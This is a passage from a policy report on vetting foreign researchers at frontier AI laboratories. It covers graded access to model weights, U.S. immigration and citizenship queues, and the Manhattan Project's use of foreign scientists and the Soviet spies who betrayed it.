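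The government also has trouble checking foreign records. An American investigator can't call a police station in Wuhan to confirm what a candidate did there at 22, and trying might alert the intelligence service the investigator is worried about. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled what would count as equivalent screening for non-U.S. citizens.

The problem is smaller for somebody who arrived at 18 and has since spent ten years at American universities and companies, because there are US records of most of their adult life. For a recent arrival, a laboratory can start with limited access and widen it over time. Thiergart and colleagues would allow provisional access during vetting if other controls made up for the missing information. A laboratory that limits access in this way might have to wait a year or two before a new recruit could do the job it hired them for.

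The senators' hardest case, the loyal engineer who comes under pressure three years after joining, needs a different remedy. The laboratory may never discover the threat to her father unless she reports it. Rules on reporting foreign contacts help only if she expects reporting to be safer than silence. If the first person to come forward loses her access and then her job, her colleagues will conclude that they should stay silent. *AI Security Priorities* recommends that staff report worrying contacts early, but a laboratory would also have to promise to try to keep employing those who do. Even then, some people will say nothing, and vetting offers no good way to prevent that.

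Senior people are also a weak point. A grading scheme that exempts the chief executive leaves out someone who knows the whole research plan. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that an approach to an executive may begin with drinks or a business introduction, long before anyone asks for a secret. By the time a security officer objects, the executive may not want to listen.

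### Secret advice about an employee

Somebody who is refused a clearance can normally learn why and appeal. NSPM-11 creates no enforceable rights, and Khawam and Schnabel do not propose an appeal process. An agency could object to Mei, the Chinese engineer with a green card, because of an uncle she last saw when she was six, and advise Anthropic against letting her work with model weights. The company might then move her to another team, and she might never learn about the agency's objection.

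If Mei claimed discrimination, the company might also be unable to show a court the evidence behind its decision, or even to see that evidence itself. Title VII's exception for national security probably doesn't cover a recommendation made under a voluntary partnership.

The government could reduce the unfairness by giving the employee an unclassified summary and letting officials from outside the agency review the advice. That would take time and might reveal something to a real spy. But the government accepts the same delay and risk in the clearance system, which deals with more sensitive secrets than most of those in a commercial laboratory.

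### How grading can become a nationality rule

A laboratory could end up excluding people by nationality without deciding to. A manager with a deadline may choose Harriet, who is British, over Jun, who is Chinese, for a sensitive post because her checks will finish sooner. If enough managers do this, Chinese staff will disappear from the higher grades.

Thiergart and colleagues build on a federal catalogue of security controls that lists citizenship and nationality among the possible criteria for screening outside developers. Khawam and Schnabel themselves accept that Chinese nationals may have to stay out of some weapons-related tests.

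They reply that exclusion from a few tests is much better than exclusion from frontier models altogether, and for Jun it clearly is. Asking about contacts also covers people whom a passport rule would miss. Farhad, the Iranian-born American, can see anything that export law controls, but a review of his contacts would cover relatives in Iran. To detect an unofficial nationality rule, a laboratory could compare refusals and waiting times for Chinese and British staff with similar jobs. It would also need to look at the contacts behind each refusal, since almost any Chinese citizen will have more contacts in China than a British colleague has.

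### Small teams and locked rooms

Researchers may resist the system even if they pass every check. *AI Security Priorities* warns that excessive restrictions can slow research, put off talented recruits and leave a laboratory dependent on one or two people with the right access. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding environments inside the enclaves that hold the weights and requires staff to test and sign all code before it runs there. That is a serious nuisance for researchers used to changing a line and seeing the result at once.

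Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the damage by allowing quick experiments elsewhere on the secure network. Many researchers could then work without direct access to the weights, so the burden would fall mainly on people who need that access, including those who study a model's inner workings, often to make it safer.

Methods are harder to divide up this way. Five people trying to fix a failed training run each need to know what the others have tried, so a laboratory worried mainly about its methods would have to choose between smaller teams and trusting more people.

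## The case for keeping foreign researchers and speeding their citizenship

In April 2026, OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan proposed a faster path to citizenship for foreign researchers, on the view that a country gains more security by attracting the people who can build frontier models than by shutting them out. Unlike background checks and graded access, this would change a researcher's legal status. She also had a practical reason to propose it. At an earlier conference covered by ClearanceJobs, she said, "Roughly half of our research team aren't U.S. persons." In export-control terms, that would mean about half the team held temporary visas or worked abroad, but she may have meant only that they were not citizens.

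### A proposal older than OpenAI's interest in it

Congress set up the National Security Commission on AI in 2018, with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as its chair. Its final report, in March 2021, recommended a green card for everyone who earned a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at an accredited American university. It also recommended doubling the number of employment-based green cards and creating a visa for specialists in emerging technologies. The commissioners argued that such immigration would slow China down as well as help the United States. Unlike Mulligan, they did not ask for faster citizenship.

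In February 2022 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have exempted people with such doctorates from the annual limits on green cards, but the provision was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. Reformers have since looked for steps the government can take without Congress. *Winning the Global Race for Artificial Intelligence Expertise*, a review of the routes to permanent residence, prefers legislation but lists changes that agencies could make under existing law. The Institute for Progress's *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) makes eleven recommendations, mostly to cut red tape and waiting times. Burke's *National Security AI Entrepreneur Visa* (2024) proposes a separate route for founders of companies whose technology has both civil and military uses.

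The Trump White House has shown little interest in recruiting foreign AI researchers. President Biden's executive order on AI made attracting foreign talent a priority, but President Trump's did not mention easing immigration, according to Brookings' *Trump's immigration policies may threaten American AI leadership*. In July 2025, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, largely avoided a question about how the administration meant to bring in the world's best AI researchers, according to *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus 2025).

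### One country's recruit is another's loss

The argument starts from the premise that good researchers are scarce and free to move. According to Burke, immigrants founded or co-founded 65 percent of the companies on the 2023 Forbes list of 50 leading AI firms. Neufeld (2026) told Congress that over 70 percent of the immigrant founders of top American AI start-ups first came on student visas, and he described work visas and green cards as mainly a way of keeping people whom universities have already recruited. These figures don't measure how many of the companies Americans would have started anyway, but they do show that a country can lose future founders by making graduates leave.

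An essay in War on the Rocks, a website on military strategy, describes the competition for AI researchers as having three parts: keeping American researchers, capturing foreign ones and targeting the adversary's. Lohn told the congressional commission that the United States has a good record of drawing talented people from other countries and keeping them. He added that China had used rewards and coercion to bring AI researchers back, and that American policies that repelled foreigners had helped China do so.

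The argument that hiring foreign researchers deprives China of talent is strongest for Chinese researchers, who are also the ones the Republican senators most want to exclude. An engineer from Bangalore or Toronto adds as much to an American laboratory, but China loses nothing when she moves there unless it would otherwise have hired her. Even a Chinese researcher's departure is a large loss to China only if few others there could do the same work.

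Supporters also warn that suspicion drives away loyal people. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which has campaigned against reviving the Justice Department's China Initiative, surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in 2021 and 2022. About 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology, but 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Many who think about leaving may never do so, and frightened people may have been more likely to answer. Still, if a security policy made even a small part of that group leave, the country could lose more researchers than there are spies to catch.

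Secure status may also make employees less likely to hide threats to their families, the problem that vetting handles worst. An engineer on an H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, usually has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave if she loses her job. If she tells her employer that someone has approached her father, she may risk her right to stay in the country, while a citizen would risk only the job. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, but it is a better reason to expect citizenship to improve security than the hope that an oath will make people loyal.

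### Queues by country of birth

The law provides about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, and workers' spouses and children take a large share. People born in any one country can normally receive at most about 7 percent. India and China have far more applicants than that limit allows, so people born there wait. Birthplace determines which queue a person joins, so an engineer born in Mumbai who has become a Canadian citizen waits in the Indian queue, although the Commerce Department's export rules treat her as Canadian. If she marries a man born in France, she can use his birthplace instead.

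The State Department publishes cutoff dates for the green card queues each month. In October 2025, green cards in the EB-2 category, for people with advanced degrees, were available to Indians who had joined the queue before April 2013 and Chinese applicants who had joined before April 2021. Researchers with outstanding records can use a faster category, EB-1, where the cutoffs were February 2022 for India and December 2022 for China. Neufeld (2025) criticizes the government for rationing permanent residence "severely" while promising it "liberally", and for never deciding who should come first. He thinks a gradual decline is more likely than a sudden collapse, with the United States becoming one option among several for ambitious scientists.

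Around the start of 2026, the administration began selling a "gold card", under which a company can pay $2 million to sponsor an employee for permanent residence. That is affordable for a laboratory competing for a star researcher, but the card uses the ordinary supply of EB-1 and EB-2 visas, so Indian nationals still have to queue. In January 2026, however, the immigration service extended a freeze on pending applications, including those for green cards and citizenship, to nationals of 39 countries. The list included Iran but not India or China.

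### The $100,000 visa fee

On 19 September 2025 the president announced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B workers, initially for twelve months. The government later explained that the fee applied mainly to people hired from abroad and not to students changing status inside the country, which is the usual route into a frontier laboratory. A company that pays researchers several times that sum can afford the fee, but a university or small start-up often cannot.

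A federal judge in Washington upheld the fee that December. In June 2026 another federal judge, Leo Sorokin, struck it down in a case brought by 20 states, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*. The following month, the administration failed to get it restored, as Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026) reports. Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies* reports that a judge in California also threw out the policies for collecting the fee because the agencies had broken the rules for making regulations.

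The rulings did not ease the shortage of visas. The government issues 65,000 H-1Bs a year plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, and it holds a lottery when more people apply. Since early 2026 the lottery has favoured higher-paid workers, which should help AI laboratories. Myers (2026) argues in *Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States* that uncertainty may itself put people off. A student choosing a doctoral programme has to guess what the rules will be six years later.

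### From first visa to clearance

Suppose three people arrived on student visas at 22: Jun, the Chinese engineer; Harriet, his British colleague; and Priya, who was born in India. Each spends five years on a doctorate, then works for a year under the scheme that lets technical graduates stay for up to three years. In the sixth year each gets an H-1B, and the employer applies for a green card. A permanent resident can normally apply for citizenship after five years, or three if married to a citizen. In the table, each waits as long for a green card as people at the front of the queue in October 2025 had waited, and time for paperwork is left out.

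| Researcher and category | Green card, years after arrival | Can apply for citizenship, years after arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Harriet, EB-1 | 6 | 11 |
| Jun, EB-1 | 9 | 14 |
| Jun, EB-2 | 10½ | 15½ |
| Priya, EB-1 | 9½ | 14½ |
| Priya, EB-2 | 18½ | 23½ |

None of them can be considered for a clearance until they have taken the oath, and the investigation may last several months or more than a year. Jun would be at least 36 by then. Priya would be about 46 on the slower route, and possibly older, because someone joining the Indian EB-2 queue today could wait much longer than those now at the front. If Congress or the administration ended the program that lets foreign students work after graduation, as Trump's choice to run the immigration service said he wanted, all of them would need an H-1B as soon as they finished their studies.

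An "accelerated pathway" could mean a shorter queue for the green card, a shorter wait after it, or both. Cutting the five-year wait to one year would let Priya, on the EB-2 route, apply for citizenship after 19½ years, while abolishing the queue would let her apply after 11. Either reform would help Jun, on the EB-1 route, about equally, since he could apply after 10 or 11 years.

The law already has a few narrow fast tracks. The government can naturalise up to five people a year after one year's residence if they have made an extraordinary contribution to national security or intelligence. The CIA director, with other officials' agreement, can admit up to 100 people a year, including family members, as permanent residents. In 1992 Congress offered green cards to 750 scientists from the former Soviet Union without requiring a job offer, partly to keep weapons experts from working for hostile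 states. A scheme for AI researchers could copy any of these with a higher limit.

How much the country would gain depends on the work. In a commercial laboratory, a green card would spare Jun the wait for export licences, and citizenship would add little more. But citizenship would make him eligible for classified contracts and for a government project that requires clearances.

### Allies as partners

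Some proposals favour particular countries instead of particular skills. The Niskanen Center's *Congress should create a new visa for AI talent from NATO allies* argues that such a visa would encourage allied governments to align with American security priorities. In return, their citizens could take knowledge home and use it commercially. That exchange makes sense for ordinary technology, but it would alarm a laboratory trying to keep a training method secret.

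In a closer partnership, allied governments would vouch for their own citizens. Britain can check a British engineer's police record, former employers and foreign contacts far more easily than an American investigator can. Precedents include the military export rule that accepts a clearance from a foreign company's own government, and the Manhattan Project's British Mission, whose members Britain had vetted. But the United States would have to trust every participating government's standards, and one careless ally could let a spy into the whole project. The allies would also want something in return, probably guaranteed access to the models, after the June order cut them off without warning.

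The scheme would not help Jun or Priya either, because China will not vouch for engineers at OpenAI and India is not a treaty ally. The scheme could supplement a faster path to citizenship but not replace one, because it leaves out the two countries with the longest queues.

### Parents in Chengdu, and other objections

An engineer with parents in China is still open to pressure after she becomes an American citizen, but she can then sponsor them for green cards. Citizens 21 or older can do this with no annual limit, while permanent residents cannot sponsor parents at all. Some parents will not want to leave China, and the Chinese government may not let others go. For other families, moving the parents would remove the most obvious means of pressure.

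A fast track could also be exploited. Carter (2026) reported in *OpenAI worker terminated after recording device found at company* that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi green-card holder accused of hiding a recorder in an executive meeting room, had worked at OpenAI since 2025. The allegation is unproven, but a scheme that gave laboratory staff citizenship after about a year might have made him a citizen before his arrest. The government can revoke a clearance in a day, but to revoke citizenship it generally has to prove in court that the person obtained it unlawfully or by deceit.

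Supporters can reply that citizenship need not bring access to sensitive work. A newly naturalised engineer would still have to pass the clearance process, and her laboratory could still refuse to let her copy model weights. The long wait gives investigators a longer record to examine, but even Harriet, in the table, has spent six years in the country before she gets a green card. A law could count those years towards the five required for citizenship. That would shorten the wait without naturalising people investigators know little about, though it would do little for somebody recruited directly from abroad, whose history is harder to check.

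Qasar Younis, an executive whose firm Applied Intuition works closely with the Pentagon, also worries about Chinese espionage, but he wants the United States to attract people with doctorates from China and Russia. He asks in Fortune's *Inside Washington's tech summit* for policies aimed at adversaries "but not everybody". He does not explain how to admit Chinese researchers while keeping out Chinese spies, and faster citizenship cannot do that without vetting.

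Others object that openness works for university science, where a 1985 presidential directive favours it, but not for model weights, which a rival could run the day it obtained them. This is a good argument against Niskanen's version but a weaker one against Mulligan's, because a laboratory can hire from everywhere and still keep its methods secret.

Faster green cards for AI researchers may also be unfair to other applicants. Unless Congress creates more green cards, every researcher who moves up the queue pushes somebody else back, perhaps a doctor who has waited since 2013. A separate allocation would avoid this, but it would mean a fight in Congress. The laboratories would find it easier to recruit but would lose some hold over their staff, since an engineer with a green card or an American passport can leave for a competitor without needing a visa sponsor.

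## How the Manhattan Project used foreign scientists, and who betrayed it

Both sides in the argument over foreign researchers appeal to the Manhattan Project, which the United States ran with Britain and Canada during the Second World War. Senator Heinrich said the project had relied on scientists from enemy countries, naming Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe. In 1950, Britain arrested the physicist Klaus Fuchs for giving the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union. Senator John Bricker drew the opposite lesson from Heinrich's, saying he had "always opposed the use of foreign scientists on atomic projects", as Kassimeris and Price recount in *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (2023). Both senators had a case, since foreigners got the project started and held some of its leading posts, but the spy who did the most damage was also a foreigner.

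### Refugees shut out of radar

Early in 1940, two physicists at Birmingham University, Otto Frisch from Vienna and Rudolf Peierls from Berlin, could not join its most secret research, which was on radar, because of where they came from. They worked instead on how much uranium a bomb would need, which seemed less urgent. A bomb requires a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more atoms. Most physicists assumed that this would take tons of ordinary uranium. Frisch and Peierls considered a rare form, uranium-235, which splits far more easily, and calculated that a ball of 1 to 10 kilograms could explode with the force of thousands of tons of TNT.

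Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* calls the Frisch-Peierls memorandum the "Magna Carta of the nuclear age". Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt the year before had warned only vaguely that a bomb might be possible. Frisch and Peierls supplied the technical argument and proposed that Britain build the weapon as a deterrent in case Germany got one first. By September 1941 Britain had become the first country to decide to make an atomic bomb. Roosevelt's chief science advisers had at first responded to the British findings by asking whether uranium research should continue.

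The rule that kept the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls out of secret radar work left them free to start work on the atomic bomb. This was luck, so nobody could base a security policy on it.

Refugees started the American work too. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian, had thought of the chain reaction in London in 1933. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, he borrowed money in 1939 to test the idea at Columbia University. Fermi, who had left Italy because its race laws threatened his Jewish wife, was doing similar experiments there. That summer Szilard and two other Hungarians, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, got Einstein to write to Roosevelt, who set up a committee in response. All three Hungarians attended its first meeting. According to the official 1945 account in Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, a memorandum by Szilard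 guided much of the committee's early discussion, and the Army and Navy then provided $6,000 for materials.

Szilard, a foreigner whom the Army would later want to lock up, was also one of the first people to press for secrecy in American nuclear research. He wanted physicists to stop publishing results that might help Germany. Fermi disagreed, but Szilard got his way, and their uranium results stayed unpublished until after the war, as Byers recounts in *Fermi and Szilard* (2002).

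Fermi's team started the world's first nuclear reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942. At Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, the German-born Bethe ran the theoretical division, and Teller studied the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. George Kistiakowsky, who came from Ukraine and had fought the Bolsheviks in the Russian Civil War, ran the explosives division. All three were American citizens by then. Fermi was still an Italian citizen when his reactor started, and became an American in July 1944.

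### The British Mission

Britain soon lost its lead. Its leaders had been unenthusiastic when Roosevelt suggested a joint project, because they thought they were ahead. A year later, Brown writes, the country lacked the steel and the skilled workers for even a pilot plant to separate uranium, and the Americans were reluctant to let British scientists in. Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943 that their countries would pool their work on the bomb, would not use it against anybody without each other's consent, and would not tell third parties about it.

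The British Mission began arriving that December under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. One group went to New York to help design a gaseous diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through very fine barriers. Another 35 scientists worked in Berkeley on separating uranium with magnets, and 19 went to Los Alamos. There they joined American teams, mostly working on assembling the bomb and on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium core by squeezing it with explosives. Several of them, including Frisch, Peierls and Fuchs, were German or Austrian refugees who had recently become British.

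Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reported in *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) that American scientists were "almost unanimous" in crediting British and Canadian colleagues with making the bomb possible in the time available. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project and disliked working with the British, called their help useful but not vital. Yet he also doubted that there would have been a bomb in time for Hiroshima without Britain's early interest in one. His two judgements are consistent if the British contributed most before 1942, when they persuaded Washington that a bomb could be built.

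### Enemy aliens on secret work

On 13 August 1940 Lieutenant Colonel S. V. Constant, an Army intelligence officer, reported on Fermi and Szilard. He called Fermi "undoubtedly a Fascist" and Szilard "very pro-German", and concluded of each that "employment of this person on secret work is not recommended", as quoted in The New York Review of Books. Fermi was not a fascist, and Szilard, a Jew who had fled Berlin in 1933, was terrified of the Germans. Constant also misspelled Szilard's name. Byers notes that the report, which cited "highly reliable sources", reflected nothing the FBI had learned from interviewing Einstein and Wigner, who knew the men.

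If officials had listened to Constant, the first reactor would probably have come later. The Review's article holds that the bomb would not have been built, which is too strong, since Britain was pursuing it separately. Constant had looked at two individuals and not just at their passports, but an investigator who relies on gossip can do as much harm as a bad rule.

When the United States went to war with Italy in December 1941, Fermi became an enemy alien. For most of the next year, while he was designing the reactor, he needed official permission to travel between New York and Chicago. In October 1942 the government stopped treating Italians as enemy aliens, and Fermi received a security clearance.

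Szilard had a harder time. That same month Groves drafted a letter to the attorney general calling him an "enemy alien" and proposing that he "be interned for the duration of the war". Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, stopped the letter with a hasty telegram, but Groves had agents follow Szilard anyway. Szilard sometimes evaded them and then invited them in for coffee.

In June 1943 security officials suggested ending their surveillance of Szilard because it had turned up nothing. Groves refused, "despite the barrenness of the results", arguing that one letter or telephone call every three months would be enough to pass vital information. That argument applies to anyone who knows secrets, so no amount of clean behaviour could have cleared Szilard. In July 1945, while Szilard was collecting signatures on a petition about the use of the bomb, Groves was still looking for evidence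 against him. He wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser and Szilard's former employer, to ask about a meeting between the two men (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*), but he never found any evidence.

Citizenship helped, but officials were flexible about it. Szilard became an American in 1943. Frisch became British within days so that he could go to Los Alamos. Joseph Rotblat, a Pole, refused to change his nationality because he meant to go home after the war, and the Americans admitted him anyway. He left late in 1944, when it was clear that Germany had no bomb.

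The Americans were stricter with the laboratory in Montreal, where Britain had sent a team that included several scientists from France, because they expected the French to take home whatever they learned. After the Quebec Agreement, the Americans gave Montreal used uranium from one of their reactors but not the chemistry for extracting plutonium from it. The French chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt and his colleagues worked out a process themselves, and Goldschmidt later used what he knew in France's atomic programme.

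Groves also knowingly employed people he distrusted. When he handed the project over to civilians after the war, he warned his successor that he doubted the loyalty of some of its staff, according to The Nuclear Secrecy Blog. He evidently thought he could not spare them during the war.

### Six spies

The project tried to limit the damage spies could do by telling most staff only what their own jobs required. Many did not know they were working on a bomb. According to the Joint Committee, about 200,000 people took part in the three countries, and only a few hundred could have told the Soviet Union much of importance.

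Historians now know of six people who worked inside the project and passed information to the Soviet Union.

| Spy | Birthplace, and citizenship on the project | Way in | What the spy passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Germany; British from 1942 | British clearance, which the Americans accepted | Gaseous diffusion, implosion, early ideas for the hydrogen bomb |
| Alan Nunn May | Britain; British | British clearance for the Montreal team | A report on what he knew, and two samples of uranium |
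| Theodore Hall | New York; American | Recruitment from Harvard at 18 | Details of the implosion bomb |
| David Greenglass | New York; American | Army posting as a machinist | Sketches of moulds for the explosives, and a rough account of the bomb |
| George Koval | Iowa; American | Army posting and a top-secret clearance | Production at Oak Ridge, and of polonium at Dayton |
| Oscar Seborer | New York; American | Army posting as a technician | Not known in detail; he worked on the firing circuit |

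Four of the six were American by birth, and Nunn May was British by birth. According to Pruitt, John Cairncross, a British civil servant who worked outside the project's laboratories, gave Moscow a list of American atomic scientists.

Koval, who was born in the United States, is the strongest case against judging loyalty by birthplace. His parents, Jewish immigrants from Russia, moved the family back to the Soviet Union in 1932. Soviet military intelligence recruited him there and sent him to New York, where he registered for the American draft under his real name, as The Dayton Jewish Observer's *The Soviet spy who stole atomic secrets in Dayton* describes. The Army drafted him, noticed his extraordinary test score and trained him as an engineer. In 1944 it posted him to Oak Ridge, the uranium complex in Tennessee. He measured radiation there, so he could drive his jeep almost anywhere on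 the site, according to a book review published by the CIA (2021).

The historian Robert Norris calls Koval's posting "a lucky hit" for Soviet intelligence, which could not have arranged it. The public learned about Koval only in 2007, when Vladimir Putin gave him a posthumous medal (Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*). Koval was from Sioux City, so a nationality check would not have stopped him, but a check of where he had spent the previous ten years might have.

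Seborer came to light even later. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, found him in FBI files about two brothers who had informed on the American Communist Party. Seborer's own brothers and sister moved in communist circles, and one brother's close friend was a lawyer for the Soviet purchasing agency in New York. The lawyer wrote on a slip of paper that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", then burned the slip. In *Oscar Seborer*, the Los Alamos historian Carr (2020) doubts that he could have, finding that an Army technician in Seborer's post would have known a few electronic components well and almost nothing about making uranium or plutonium.

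Greenglass had much the same trouble when a Soviet official asked him for a formula concerning the explosives, which he could not supply because he had no scientific training. When the courier Harry Gold later offered to visit both Fuchs and Greenglass again, his superior told him not to bother with Greenglass.

As a senior theorist, Fuchs could attend meetings across the divisions. He had worked on both enriching uranium and designing the bomb, a combination that Carr describes as nearly unique. Compartmentalization had kept the technicians from learning much, but it did little to limit what Fuchs learned, because his work required him to know how the parts fitted together.

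Bruno Pontecorvo may have been a seventh spy. He was an Italian physicist who joined the Montreal team in early 1943, became British in 1948, and vanished into the Soviet Union with his family in September 1950. The Joint Committee ranked him as the second most damaging "betrayer" but conceded that he might have given nothing away before he left. It counted him because he had taken everything he knew to Moscow. Nobody has settled whether he spied in the 1940s, so he doesn't belong in a count of proven cases.

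All six had communism in common. The Joint Committee thought it was their main motive, and believed Soviet officers pressed small payments on their agents to be able to blackmail them. Nunn May took $500. None of the six is known to have acted because someone threatened a relative, which is the danger that most worries supporters of excluding foreign nationals today.

No background check exposed any of the six. Codebreakers identified Fuchs and Hall, a defector's papers exposed Nunn May, and Gold led the FBI to Greenglass. This does not show that checks were useless, because a list of known spies omits any whom the checks kept out, and so is bound to make screening look worse than it was.

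### How Fuchs got in

Fuchs was born in 1911, the son of a Protestant pastor, and joined the German Communist Party as a student. He fled to Britain in 1933 and took a doctorate in physics. Early in the war the British interned him as an enemy national and shipped him to Canada. He was back in Edinburgh by 1941. Peierls needed a good theorist and recruited him that year for the British bomb project.

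British officials knew about a Gestapo report that called Fuchs a communist, but they could not check it, and a Nazi accusation against a refugee was poor evidence. Kassimeris and Price write that he got his clearance despite MI5's concerns, with Peierls vouching for him. During the war Britain cleared many other scientists with communist sympathies whom it would have refused in peacetime. According to Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, an independent researcher's account, the checks continued for months while Fuchs was already at work, and some MI5 officers were later horrified that ministries had let his career advance before the vetting was complete.

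MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* dates Fuchs's first offer to the Soviet Union to late 1941, though The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* gives 1942. If MI5 is right, he was already a spy when he became a British citizen in August 1942. Citizenship had no visible effect on his loyalty, but it made him easier to send to America.

The British certified to Groves's organisation that Fuchs could be trusted, and the Americans accepted this "without further inquiry". The Joint Committee explained that the Americans asked for no evidence because Britain was a sovereign country, and that they could hardly have investigated Fuchs themselves, since he had spent most of his life in Germany. In 1947 Fuchs wanted to visit the United States for a conference about which atomic secrets to release. The British asked for clearance on 22 October, and the Americans granted it on 7 November.

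The British let Klaus Fuchs start work before they had finished their inquiries into him, and the Americans treated the result as final. Each government therefore relied on a check that nobody had done properly, which is a reason to study the case before letting allies vouch for their own citizens today.

A second check also failed to catch Fuchs. In late 1946 the security officer at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, raised doubts about him, and MI5 watched him for several months from January 1947. It found nothing because he had temporarily broken off contact with his Soviet handlers. American codebreakers eventually read Soviet messages about a spy in the British Mission, and investigators narrowed the search to Fuchs and Peierls. Both were German-born, so their origins could not help investigators distinguish Fuchs, the spy, from Peierls, who had done as much as anyone to begin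 the project.

In 1949 Fuchs told the authorities at Harwell that his father was moving to the Soviet zone of Germany, which might be a security problem. An MI5 interrogator used this as a reason to talk to him, won his confidence over several months, and got a confession in January 1950.

### What a nationality rule would have changed

The effect of excluding foreigners depends on the rule, and on who applied it and when.

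| Rule | Known spies it would have kept out | Others it would have kept out |
|---|---|---|
| No enemy nationals, in Britain in 1941 | Fuchs | Frisch |
| No enemy nationals, in America from 1942 | None, since Fuchs was now British | Fermi and Szilard, until they became Americans |
| American citizens only | Fuchs, and Nunn May on his visits to Chicago | Fermi and Szilard for the same period, and the whole British Mission |
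| Americans by birth only | The same two | Also Bethe, Teller, Wigner and Kistiakowsky, and Fermi and Szilard throughout |
| Nobody with communist ties | Most of the six, if investigators had found the ties | Probably J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos |

Supporters of exclusion can fairly answer that Fuchs was more useful to Moscow than the other five combined, so a rule that stopped only him would still have been valuable. They can add that one of the 19 British scientists at Los Alamos was a spy, compared with three known spies among the thousands of Americans there. But a rate based on a single case is very unreliable, and most of those Americans never had access like his. Fuchs also helped the project. Bethe called him "one of the most valuable men in my division", and he developed the theory of the control system for the diffusion plant.

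The British rule of 1941 would have stopped Fuchs while excluding few of his colleagues, and Frisch had already written his memorandum by then. That makes it look like the best option in the table, but officials in 1941 could not have known which German-speaking refugee would turn out to be a spy. The same reasoning a year or two earlier might have kept Frisch and Peierls out of Birmingham.

Screening for communist ties would have matched the threat much better than screening for nationality. Greenglass had joined the Young Communist League at 16, and Seborer's family would have worried any investigator who looked into it. The Army did not look hard, because the Soviet Union was an ally and it mainly feared German spies. But screening for communist ties might also have excluded Oppenheimer, whose brother, wife and friends included communists or former communists. Groves had to overrule his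 own security officers to clear him.

Most estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project fall between one and two years. Groves and Oppenheimer each put Fuchs's share at up to about a year. Gordon Dean, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, said between one and two years (*Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*), and the Joint Committee settled on at least 18 months for Fuchs, Pontecorvo, Nunn May and Greenglass combined. A Cambridge doctoral thesis, *British and American counter-intelligence and the atom spies, 1941-1950*, concludes that the atom spies brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least a year. The *New York Times* science writer William Laurence guessed much higher, at between three and ten years.

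These figures are educated guesses about what would have happened otherwise. Soviet scientists were good, and even with stolen information they still had to find uranium and build reactors. The Soviets would also have kept some of the time saved without Fuchs. Hall had independently described the implosion bomb, and the Joint Committee thought that Greenglass would have taken on "far greater importance" if there had been no Fuchs.

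A citizens-only rule would also have delayed the American bomb. The Joint Committee expected a material delay without the British and Canadians, even before counting the loss of Fermi. The bomb was ready in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered and one month before Japan did, so even a short delay might have meant that it played no part in the war. The US government would certainly have seen that as a drawback, though people who think the bombing of Japan was wrong may not.

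### Shutting out the British

After the war, the United States adopted something close to a nationality rule. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, which moved the project from the Army to a civilian commission. The Act made it a crime, in some cases punishable by death, to disclose "restricted data", which included civilian as well as military information. It made no exception for Britain, despite what Roosevelt had promised.

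McMahon's original bill had allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries. In February 1946, news broke of the Soviet spy ring in Canada that included Nunn May. Brown notes that the bill's "Dissemination of Information" section became "Control of Information". The Quebec Agreement was still secret, and officials had to disclose it to Congress the following year.

British ministers responded in January 1947 by secretly deciding to build their own bomb. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, said it had to have "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". William Penney, who had been at Los Alamos, led the work on the weapon, and Fuchs helped until his arrest. Britain tested a plutonium bomb off the coast of Australia in October 1952, six years after the Act.

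So the Act did not keep Britain from getting the bomb, because members of the British Mission had gone home knowing much of what Britain needed. But it made Britain use scarce money and scientists on problems the Americans had already solved, and it deprived the Americans of whatever the British might have contributed in those years.

The Act's defenders can cite the Joint Committee's 1951 claim that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had successfully stolen American atomic secrets since mid-1946. They can also point to Britain, where Fuchs was still reporting to Moscow from Harwell in those years, and to Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who dealt with atomic matters at the Washington embassy until 1948 and defected in 1951. American officials who thought Britain careless with secrets were right. But the risk came from British vetting and had little to do with where Britain's scientists had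 grown up, since Maclean and Nunn May were both born British. The Act also came too late to protect the most important secrets, which Fuchs had passed on before he left Los Alamos in June 1946.

Klaus Fuchs's arrest in February 1950 halted talks on renewed cooperation. British government historians argue in *What's the Context?* (2020) that the case did not fundamentally change the relationship, partly because the Americans had also found spies among their own people. Brown, however, thinks it ended the small chance of a joint weapons programme. Full exchange resumed only with a new agreement in 1958, after Britain had shown that it could develop nuclear weapons alone.

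### Where the comparison breaks down

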